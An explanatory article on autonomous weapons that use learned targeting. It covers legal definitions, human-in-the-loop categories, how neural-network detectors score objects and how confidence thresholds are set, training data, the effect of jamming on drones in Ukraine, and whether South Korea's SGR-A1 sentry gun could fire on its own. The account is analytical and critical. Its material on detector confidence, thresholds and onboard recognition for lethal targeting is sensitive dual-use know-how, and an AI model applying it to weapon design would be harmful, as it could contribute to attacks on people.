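# Autonomous weapons with learned targeting: how they work, where they have been used, and the case for and against them

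## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does learning change?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has switched it on. Autonomous weapons, nicknamed "killer robots", include guns on ships' decks, missiles, mines and small drones. Armed forces have owned such weapons for more than forty years. The newer ones differ mainly in how they recognise a target. Engineers used to write rules for what the weapon should look for, but a growing number of weapons now use a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. States have argued about limits for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two years.

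The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

Autonomy in this sense describes particular functions rather than a whole machine. A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself while its pilot controls every shot. Military planners break an attack into steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that automation is more troubling at some steps than at others. Software that keeps a camera on a vehicle a soldier has identified raises far fewer worries than software that finds the vehicle itself. The dispute is about two functions, selecting a target and attacking it.

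The term "selecting" is ambiguous. If an operator sends a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type and it hits a truck, it is unclear whether the operator or the weapon selected the truck. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that people and the weapon always share the work. People choose the category of target, build the target profile (the description against which the weapon compares its sensor data), and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds the individual object that fits. The question for any given weapon is therefore which parts of the selection people finish before launch and which they leave to the machine.

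### Three definitions and a hard case

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition explicitly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, similarly describes them as weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

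The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which state delegations discuss the subject, adopted a third version by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, analyses the wording phrase by phrase. The Group's text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by its operator.

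The mention of loss of life excludes few weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that many weapons designed only to hit equipment are capable of killing someone, for instance when debris falls on an inhabited area. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a weapon stays in the class even if somebody can use it merely to damage objects. The word "capable" affects the definition's scope more. Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair put on record the understanding that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had considered wording based on those two criteria but did not adopt it. The chair's statement appears in an automatic United Nations transcript with no official status.

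The American directive and the ICRC's definition can classify the same use of a weapon differently. Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at ground targets, has a radar seeker that can search an area for armoured vehicles and steer the missile into one it finds. If a pilot sees a column of tanks and fires several missiles at it, leaving each missile to settle on its own tank, the directive would treat the shot as semi-autonomous, a category for weapons meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. If the pilot fires into a valley where nobody has seen any armour but some is probably hiding, the same missile is autonomous under the directive. The ICRC's definition has no exception for groups, so read literally it covers both shots, because the missile and not the pilot picks the tank in each.

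The answer is least certain under the CCW text. The chair distinguished a formation that the attackers have identified from a category within which the system finds its own targets, and a weapon clearly falls within the definition only in the second case. That seems to exclude the shot at the column. But if the definition depends on capability, it covers Brimstone on every flight, because the missile can search a valley whether or not the pilot wants it to. The chair's statement has support for both readings. Sari expects the questions that the wording leaves open to come back in any treaty negotiation, and this looks like one of them.

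None of the three definitions requires artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood object that wording this broad covers landmines, chatbots that pick people online and send them propaganda, and, read literally, trained attack dogs. They would restrict the term to machines and add qualifiers (target type, degree of autonomy, mobility) as each debate needs them. Stricter definitions have a worse defect, because they can exclude weapons already in use. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. A ban using that definition, which the ministry has since softened, would have applied to hardly any weapons in service. The broad definitions do include such weapons, but calling a weapon autonomous then says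 little about how dangerous it is.

### Drones with pilots and software that proposes targets

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses the target and fires. Under the American definition, a drone is also not an autonomous weapon if its pilot marks the target and software only steers the last stretch (terminal guidance).

Decision-support systems propose targets to people, who then decide on the attack. They often contain more machine learning than any missile does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. A recent example in the paper's survey is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which runs image-recognition models over data from satellites and other sensors to detect and track vehicles and buildings. Sari distinguishes such software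 from autonomous weapons because it applies no force. The rules on weapons govern an autonomous weapon, which is legally a weapon, while the software informs somebody's decision. A headquarters also has far more computing power than a munition can carry, so for the foreseeable future Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only the last steps of choosing a target, after people or other systems have done the earlier ones.

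The boundary is less clear than this suggests, and the CCW's final wording has blurred it further. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The final wording also covers components that are merely "operating together", which is a broader category. In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may strike it, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the final wording makes targeting software part of an autonomous weapon if it can contribute to such an attack.

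### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons also differ in how much control a person keeps while they are running. The usual terms for this are based on picturing an attack as a loop from sensor to shot. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself and nobody supervises it in real time.

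Writers use "on the loop" loosely. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) applies it to a self-aiming rifle that will not fire until a person has chosen the target, although by the definitions above that person is in the loop. The entry rightly does not count the ability to switch a weapon off as supervision. A commander who turns on a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector could turn it off again, but if that were enough, hardly any weapon would ever be out of the loop. The entry also classifies as out of the loop two defensive systems that do permit oversight: Phalanx, an American naval gun that shoots down missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Its reason is that people monitor and react so much more slowly than these machines that their oversight may amount to little. That stretches the definition too far, since somebody who is watching and can stop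 the weapon is on the loop, but the entry is right that such oversight may achieve little when an engagement lasts seconds.

The labels describe how a weapon is set and what its crew is doing. If a gun with a camera, a computer and a motorised mount requires a key press before each burst, the soldier at the screen is in the loop. If the crew turns off that requirement but keeps watching, the soldier is on the loop. If the crew then stops watching, no human is in or on the loop. The gun is the same in all three cases, so what the sentry guns built for the Korean border could do and how their users set them are separate questions.

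"Autonomous weapon", by contrast, refers to what the machine can do. Lundgren and Wood give the example of a missile-armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight. It is still an autonomous weapon during that flight, because its controllers may switch it to strike mode before it lands.

### Automatic weapons before machine learning

According to Sari, Phalanx entered production in 1978 and service in 1980. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Its radar searches for incoming threats. The system then evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement.

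Other old designs search for their targets. Anti-radiation missiles home on the emissions of enemy radars. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles an area and dives on a target), also homes on radar emissions. According to *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026), a crew can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits, listens for transmissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. Brimstone instead sends out its own radar beam and compares the echo with known reflections from armoured vehicles.

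Each of these weapons depends on a signature, a measurable pattern that engineers specified in advance. Phalanx's signature is roughly an object approaching the ship at great speed, and Harpy's is the pulse pattern of a known radar. Signatures work well when the target has a physical property that hardly anything else nearby shares. Sari notes that automatic weapons have so far mostly faced missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. In those settings, the weapon has less need to distinguish targets from other things.

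The signature contains little other information about the target. Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, and the radar's pulses don't indicate whether an ambulance is parked beside the antenna. A tank's echo is much the same whether its crew is fighting, surrendering or gone, and a friendly tank would return the same echo as an enemy tank of the same model. A weapon can't use a library of pulses and echoes to distinguish a rifleman from a farmer.

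These gaps matter because the law of war requires distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military gain. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians.

Whether an object is a lawful target depends on its status and surroundings, which can change while the object stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus stops being a lawful target, but its shape and heat signature don't change. This risk is much lower with tanks, warships and military radars, because they are military objectives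 by nature. Weapons that identify targets by fixed signatures have been tolerable partly because those signatures fit objects of this kind.

### What learning changes

In learned targeting, developers give a model many labelled examples of a kind of object and adjust it until it labels them correctly. The description of the target comes from this training. Wood and colleagues report that developers of decision-support systems have also moved from writing rules by hand to training on data, and that deep-learning models can now pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. Learning and autonomy are separate properties. Phalanx fires by itself using rules that engineers wrote, while MetaConstellation uses learned models but does not fire weapons.

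The learning normally ends before the weapon enters service. Some definitions of autonomy include the ability to keep learning in the field, but Lundgren and Wood argue against defining it that way. A weapon that altered its own program during use almost certainly could not go through the testing that the law requires before deployment, so the definition would decide the legal debate in advance. Under the 2025 CCW draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

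Sari's example of a fielded weapon with learned recognition is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. Its recognition mode learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares the bomb's camera images with them. As with Harpy, people decide in advance which kinds of object are lawful targets, and the weapon gathers the data, assesses the match and selects the individual object. But Sari argues that the machine's share of the work is larger, because it classifies by "proxy features standing in for the legally relevant ones". A hostile radar can be detected by the activity that makes it dangerous, whereas a camera image contains only shapes and textures that tended to go with the target in the training pictures.

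The weapon's ability to find a target, and to tell it apart from other objects, therefore depends on those pictures. If Harpy's library has a wrong or missing entry, an engineer can correct it. A learned description may instead be wrong because thousands of images all lacked something, such as a civilian vehicle that nobody thought to photograph from above.

With enough examples, a model can often learn to recognise a person carrying a rifle, or a truck half under camouflage netting at dusk. No engineer could write a usable rule for either, because the possible shapes, angles and lighting are endless. Sari therefore expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and place, which means moving from radar sites and the open sea towards people, ordinary vehicles and towns. Legal status is hardest to see in those surroundings. Even if a model reliably finds people with rifles,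 some of them will be police officers, hunters or soldiers trying to surrender. Better recognition of appearance does not establish their legal status, and it may tempt armed forces to use the weapon where that status is hardest to judge.

Learning also removes a simple way to inspect a weapon. A reviewer can open Harpy's library and list the radars it is set to attack. A trained network stores its description of targets across numerical weights, often millions of them, and a reviewer who reads the code finds the arithmetic but no entry for a turret or a rifle. The CCW experts' 2026 text includes requirements that the functioning of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC notes with approval. Reviewers can check much of this for a signature library by reading it. They have to test a learned model by running it on large numbers of images and seeing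 what it marks as a target, and the results hold only as far as those images resemble the place where the weapon will be used.

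## How does a neural network find and attack a target?

An autonomous weapon runs camera images through several programs in sequence to determine whether to attack, and often only one of them, the detector, is a neural network. The detector draws a box around each object in an image, names the object's class, such as "truck", and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards boxes that score below a cut-off called the confidence threshold. A tracker then follows the remaining objects from frame to frame, and an engagement rule determines whether the weapon attacks.

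A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. These record brightness and colour in an ordinary camera image and heat in a thermal image, where a vehicle with a warm engine stands out at night. The network's early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and corners, later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last ones produce the boxes and scores. Doing this on live video takes a lot of computation. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports that the network must process thirty or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels.

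The tracker estimates where an object will be in the next frame and looks for a match there, so the weapon can keep its course when a tree briefly hides the target. The engagement rule may require a person to press a key, which puts a human in the loop, or it may be a software condition, such as an object of a listed class staying above the threshold for several frames inside a permitted area. A reviewer can read the code for this condition even if the detector's weights are unreadable. Requiring several frames removes momentary errors, but a civilian truck that resembles an army truck in one frame will usually resemble it in the next.

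An attack can be wrong even if the detector works perfectly. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon's performance also depends on whether its target profile describes a military objective, on the sensor, on the technology that triggers the strike, and on the strike's accuracy.

### What a score of 0.9 means

For each class, the network first produces a raw number, z, which can be of any size. A function called softmax turns these numbers into scores:

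pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the raw outputs for one box are 4 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "background". Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Many detectors instead use a related function that scores each class separately, but the same caution applies to those scores.

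The scores look like probabilities because they lie between zero and one and add up to one. A model is calibrated if its scores also match its success rate, so that nine in ten of the boxes scored at about 0.9 contain the object named, but the formula doesn't ensure this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes an image classifier whose scores were too close to zero or one, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes such networks as often overconfident. Engineers check for overconfidence by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct. If 100 boxes average 0.9 and only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 0.2 in that range.

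According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the usual explanation for overconfidence is that a large network can memorise its training images and then maximise its confidence on them. Training rewards a higher score for the correct label even when the network already gets every training image right. This can't be the whole cause, because the review also cites classifiers that were overconfident despite having few parameters and plenty of data. The review adds that a standard component of modern networks can produce overconfident predictions far from the training data. This is more worrying for a weapon, because a drone over unfamiliar terrain may give a high score to a shape unlike anything in its training set.

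*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer type of network, tend to be better calibrated than older types on images similar to their training data. Engineers commonly correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers the tank's score from 0.90 to 0.68 and leaves "tank" in first place. Engineers choose the divisor using labelled images, so the correction may fail if the battlefield looks different from those images.

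Calibration also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume each image has a single correct label. If people would disagree about whether a blurred shape is an army truck, a calibrated confidence of 0.9 means only that about 90% of predictions with that score will match the recorded label.

### Choosing the threshold

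Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the real targets that it detects. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. The table shows an invented test in which a detector looks for military trucks in footage that contains 100 of them among civilian traffic.

| Threshold | Military trucks detected | Civilian trucks wrongly marked | Military trucks missed | Precision | Recall |
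|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 6 | 40 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 70 | 97% | 30% |

When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same model marks 24 fewer civilian trucks as targets but misses 30 more military trucks. Even at 0.95, it marks one civilian truck, presumably one that closely resembles an army truck. Precision would fall if the road carried more civilian traffic, even with the same model and threshold.

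People set the threshold before the weapon is used. A developer can choose it from test footage, and an armed force can insist on a stricter one near a town. Published evaluations of detectors often use conventional values such as 0.3 or 0.5, according to an observation cited in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). The paper is about fire alarms, whose designers also trade missed fires against false alarms, and it warns that well-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. For example, a well-calibrated model might give many of the real targets in a smoky scene a score of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard them all.

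Setting the threshold for a weapon means deciding how many wrongful attacks to accept in order to miss fewer targets. Test data can show this trade-off but can't determine which balance is acceptable. A low threshold is defensible in a decision-support system if an analyst really examines every box, but a weapon that fires by itself can attack whatever is boxed by mistake. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess, when they activate an autonomous weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. A commander can hardly do that without knowing roughly which errors the chosen threshold allows.

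### Where the examples come from

To train the network, people first draw boxes on images and label what each box contains. The network then produces its own boxes for the same images, a formula measures how far they differ from the human ones, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. This process repeats many times over the whole collection of images. Developers usually adapt existing technology. *Warfare* notes that weapons and driverless cars use very similar computer vision with different training data, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models. Skydio, an American company whose drones Ukraine uses for reconnaissance, originally developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes.

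Military images are harder to get than pictures of street traffic, and they go out of date. According to CSIS, a volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry began in 2022 with footage of moving Russian columns from fixed cameras along main roads. Models trained on that footage became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and the columns stopped. The team turned to drone video, in which angles, resolutions and object sizes vary far more. Volunteers and private companies helped label the data, and the team wrote common labelling rules covering matters such as resolution and season. It also built a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train models on selected parts of the main collection inside a protected system.

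According to an interview in International Policy Digest, the war has produced an estimated two million hours of frontline footage. But raw video has no labels, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. Wood and colleagues question whether the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, learned from enough data for a weapon likely to kill a vehicle's crew. Its software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, and 800,000 frames played as film last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours. The comparison with film is a little unfair, since carefully chosen stills can show far more variety than a few hours of continuous film. But it does show that the number of frames is little help in judging training data unless the developer also explains what they contain.

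Few of these images are likely to show people who are surrendering or wounded. Armies mostly film to find equipment and troops, a surrender may last seconds, and a wounded person may be half hidden in a trench. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes ways for machines to recognise protected people, treats the necessary dataset as something researchers would still have to build. The dataset would need a balanced range of combatants and non-combatants in different situations, by day and night.

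The imbalance matters because ordinary training reduces the total error. Suppose a collection shows 99,900 combatants and 100 people who are surrendering. A model that labelled everyone a combatant would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would misclassify all 100 people it should spare. Developers can give rare cases more weight, but with only 100 examples the model may learn the particular fields and uniforms in those pictures instead of the signs of surrender.

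Developers can fill some gaps in the training data with synthetic images, made with computer graphics or an image generator. They can place a rare vehicle in snow, at dusk or behind a tree, and with computer graphics the correct label comes with the picture. The images contain only the variations that somebody programmed or the generator learned, so an animated surrender, for example, shows how the animator expects people to surrender. They can also differ from real images in noise, blur and texture, so a system that does well on them still needs testing on real footage.

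### Holding, searching and judging

The term "AI targeting" covers three tasks. The easiest is tracking a target that a person has marked. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores its appearance and finds it again in each new frame. This works without identifying the object. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian technology magazine, that pilots in Ukraine still flew the drones by hand while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch.

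A drone can also lose a target after locking onto it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage of a Russian drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian developer it cites said that small drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Both figures come from people who build or use these systems, and they probably differ because cameras, targets and weather vary and because sellers exaggerate somewhat.

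Searching an area for a class of object is much harder than tracking one that a person has marked. No person has confirmed that a target is there, so the model has to classify every shape in view, at any angle and against any background. An hour's flight at thirty frames a second produces 108,000 images, and the model can make mistakes in each one. These mistakes are also more dangerous, because the drone may attack something that nobody has looked at, whereas a drone that loses a marked tank will often just miss. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the target area before any independent search.

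The manufacturers' term "last mile" autonomy can hide whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. Wood and colleagues found it applied both to weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people and to drones that use autonomy as a fallback when they lose contact with their operator. A drone that loses contact after the pilot has marked a tank only needs to keep tracking it, but one that loses contact earlier must search for a target itself or abandon the attack.

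A person's appearance does not establish whether they are a lawful target. A man lying beside a rifle may be aiming it, or he may be dying. The ICRC argues that the legal definitions "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It also stresses that signs of surrender, injury or participation in fighting depend heavily on context, and that a person's status can change quickly.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more optimistic. It rates recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people out of the fight as from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its demonstration used a standard detector to find the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, which are relatively easy to detect because they are meant to be recognised. Still, the paper is right that a model can be useful here without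 understanding the law of war, because the weapon can call off an attack if the model recognises a red cross or raised hands. The absence of such a sign does not make an attack lawful, so software that can sometimes find a reason to stop is still far from able to decide whom to attack.

A model that searches for targets has to tell apart many more objects than one that only tracks a target already chosen. More and better training images help it do this. But judging a person's status, such as whether they are a fighter or a civilian, often requires facts that aren't in the picture, such as what happened a minute earlier, and training on more images of the same kind doesn't provide those facts.

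### Why jamming moves recognition onto the drone

Most remotely piloted drones send video and receive commands by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian units place small jammers around valuable equipment, so a drone often loses its link during the final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. Recognition software on the ground would lose the video too, but software running on the drone can continue without the link.

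Drones can also avoid jamming by using a cable, so jamming does not make autonomy inevitable. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* describes drones that trail a fibre thinner than fishing line, have no radio link to jam and can fly over 30 kilometres. Stepanenko found that both armies turned to cables while machine vision was still giving them trouble. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that cable-guided drones had since grown from about a fifth to 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. A cable leaves the pilot in control until impact, but it can't serve a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres, so the pressure for onboard recognition is likely to be strongest at long range.

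Onboard recognition has to run on a small, cheap computer with limited power. Developers can use a smaller network, shrink the images, process fewer frames or store the weights with fewer digits, but each of these can reduce accuracy. For example, shrinking an image to a third of its width reduces a distant truck from 30 pixels wide to 10, which may leave too little detail to distinguish it from a van. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* gives a civilian example of the trade-off between accuracy and computation. In the experiment it describes, a second small network rescored each box from a compact detector. This gave higher precision and recall than several simpler filters but took some extra processing time.

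The Ukrainian ministry's team found that several small, specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model, according to CSIS. But a specialised model is weaker on objects outside its speciality, and may mistake an ambulance for an army truck if its training images included few civilian vehicles. If the drone is jammed, the pilot can no longer see the picture to correct the mistake.

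## Could South Korea's border sentry guns fire on their own?

A stationary gun avoids several problems of a small attack drone, because its designers need not worry much about power, communications or movement, as The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) pointed out. South Korea began funding such a gun in 2003 for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. Samsung Techwin led the work with Korea University and had prototypes in 2006. Writers often cite the gun, called the SGR-A1, as a killer robot already in service, but they disagree about whether it could fire on its own and even about where it was installed.

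### What the SGR-A1 could detect

According to Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, the sentry gun had three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, with a detection range of two miles by day and one mile at night. Its weapon was a Daewoo K3 light machine gun, which he says could engage people up to 800 metres away. Other published specifications put the detection range at four kilometres by day and two at night. All these figures probably come from the manufacturer. Some writers have confused the detection range with the firing range. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* said the robot could identify and shoot a target more than two miles away, about four times the gun's range in Velez-Green's account.

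Accounts also differ on what happened after the sensors picked up a person. According to Computerworld, which relies on the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, an alarm went to a command centre, an operator spoke to the person over the robot's audio and video link, and commanders decided whether to fire. A web page called *DMZ Tech & Robots* instead describes a spoken access code. If someone ten metres away could not give the code, the SGR-A1 could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the machine gun. The page does not specify whether a person or the software chose among these.

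Sentry guns of this kind recognise people chiefly by heat and motion and cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Samsung's software apparently did a little more, separating people from animals and other objects, according to Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

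None of these descriptions mentions a neural network. The prototypes date from 2006, about six years before such networks began to beat older methods at recognising objects in photographs. "Pattern recognition" then covered many techniques, including some that engineers trained on examples, so the SGR-A1 may have had a learned component. But it probably had more in common with Phalanx or Harpy than with a Ukrainian drone that runs a detector on live video.

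The gun could reportedly also recognise a surrender. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention arms held high, and Velez-Green describes a person dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Neither account gives an error rate. The gun might also miss a surrender by someone who can't raise both arms because they are wounded or carrying a child.

### Who decided to fire?

In 2008, researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote a report on military robots for the US Office of Naval Research. In a short passage on the SGR-A1, they said, without citing a source, that a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in a fully automatic mode. Velez-Green adds that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross and several news organisations also described an autonomous function. He does not show that any of these claims came from someone who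 had examined the gun or seen its specifications, and some may have been repeated from others.

Samsung consistently denied that the guns could fire on their own. In 2007, as Velez-Green recounts, the company told the magazine Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

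Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this as a hint that the gun had an automatic mode, since Yoo would otherwise have had no need to say that the robot shouldn't decide. The inference is weak, because an engineer who had deliberately left out an automatic mode could explain the choice in the same words. The remark does suggest that the team had considered automatic firing, which is unsurprising given that they had built software to find intruders and motors to aim the gun at them.

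The Firearm Blog reported in 2010 that Samsung Techwin had obtained an American patent for an "Automatic shooting mechanism and robot", but the patent is little evidence that the guns could fire on their own. The title could refer to a gun that determines when to fire, or only to a device that pulls the trigger when an operator presses a button. Companies also patent many things that they never put into a product.

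Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an automatic mode, because reports of autonomous killer robots had already brought them bad publicity. This is a fair reason to discount what Samsung told journalists, but it is less convincing for what Samsung told customers. Its sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, calls the SGR-1 (another name for the gun or a version of it) a "remote controlled system". Samsung would presumably have told buyers if the gun could fire by itself, and another South Korean manufacturer openly described its own gun's automatic mode.

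Both sides may be partly right. Once a gun can aim itself and fire on an electronic command, fairly simple software could make it automatic. The Californian researchers may have described what the hardware allowed, or an early prototype, while Huh was describing the guns at the border in 2010.

The evidence on the border guns favours Samsung. Press reports of the trial agree that an operator or commander gave the order to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing one of these reports, write that each robot needed at least an operator and a commander. They also write that the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. This second claim is not strong independent support, though, because its footnote leads to a 2007 article about an Israeli gun.

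No one has proven that any version of the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode. If an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, as the CCW group's chair suggested, the SGR-A1 was one only if it had such a mode.

### Where did the guns stand?

The army installed a unit in June 2010 at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010), which cited the South Korean news agency Yonhap. The unit combined two robots and cost 400 million won, about $330,000. A defence ministry spokesman said the military "has been testing such robots along the border" and declined to give details.

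Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that the guard post was on the southern side of the zone and that the army would put robots at guard posts along the whole border if the trial succeeded. Stars and Stripes reported that people operated the robots remotely "just outside the southern boundary" of the DMZ, which may describe where the guns were or only where their operators were. The trial was due to last until the end of the year.

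Boulanin and Verbruggen, however, write that South Korea never fielded sentry guns in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there. They say the army tried the SGR-A1 outside the country, notably in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017.

The armistice is a reason to doubt that the guns stood in the zone, but not proof. New Atlas, a technology website, describes the ceasefire as "frequently violated". The evidence for the trials abroad is also thin. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two press articles for them, and one is the 2010 Stars and Stripes report, whose headline places the robots on the DMZ.

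Most of these claims can be reconciled if the guard post stood at the zone's southern edge or just behind it. Journalists often use "the DMZ" loosely for the whole fortified border. Boulanin and Verbruggen may also have meant regular service when they wrote "fielded", which would not rule out a trial of six months or so. According to the trade website Security Informed, Samsung claimed that it had successfully deployed its SGR sentries "along" the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone. The claim about Korea is consistent with a trial near the boundary, if Samsung was exaggerating somewhat.

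A guard post well inside the DMZ would be harder to reconcile with the 2017 study, and so would regular service. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational, but he did not say who had reported it. The army could have put guns into service after the trial and withdrawn them before 2017. A simpler explanation is that the army tested at least one unit at the border in 2010 and never adopted the gun.

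### How a trial became a deployment

The Register was already writing about "killer robots" in March 2007, before the guns were in place, and expected them to be installed later that year. When the trial began in 2010, Agence France-Presse opened its report by stating that South Korea had "deployed" a robot capable of killing intruders, and quoted the spokesman's word "testing" only in the next sentence.

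Other coverage was also misleading. On the technology forum Slashdot, shikaisi's *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ* described remotely controlled robots that fired on an operator's order, but the headline left out the operator. Newser's *South Korea Border Robots Ready to Kill* mentioned a test run, but it also said that two killer robots "are patrolling" the border, when the machines were fixed in place. Later that year, The Firearm Blog wrote that the experimental robots could shoot at perceived threats "without human intervention", which Samsung's spokesman had denied in July.

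Later accounts left out the trial. We Are The Mighty, an American website about military life, described the guns as "now deployed in the DMZ" and treated the need for a human in the loop as the only controversy about them.

The military news site StrategyPage (2010) reported during the trial that South Korea had begun installing unmanned towers with machine guns along the DMZ. Its *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) described the towers as already installed, but it reuses whole sentences from the 2010 article. Both articles state that North Korea's last two incursions took place "four years ago", which dates the same incidents to 2006 in one and 2022 in the other.

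These writers mostly left out a qualification, such as the word "testing" or any mention of the operator who gives the order, and few seem to have invented anything. Later writers who relied on them had no reason to restore it. The many articles that call the SGR-A1 a deployed killer robot are therefore poor evidence that it was one.

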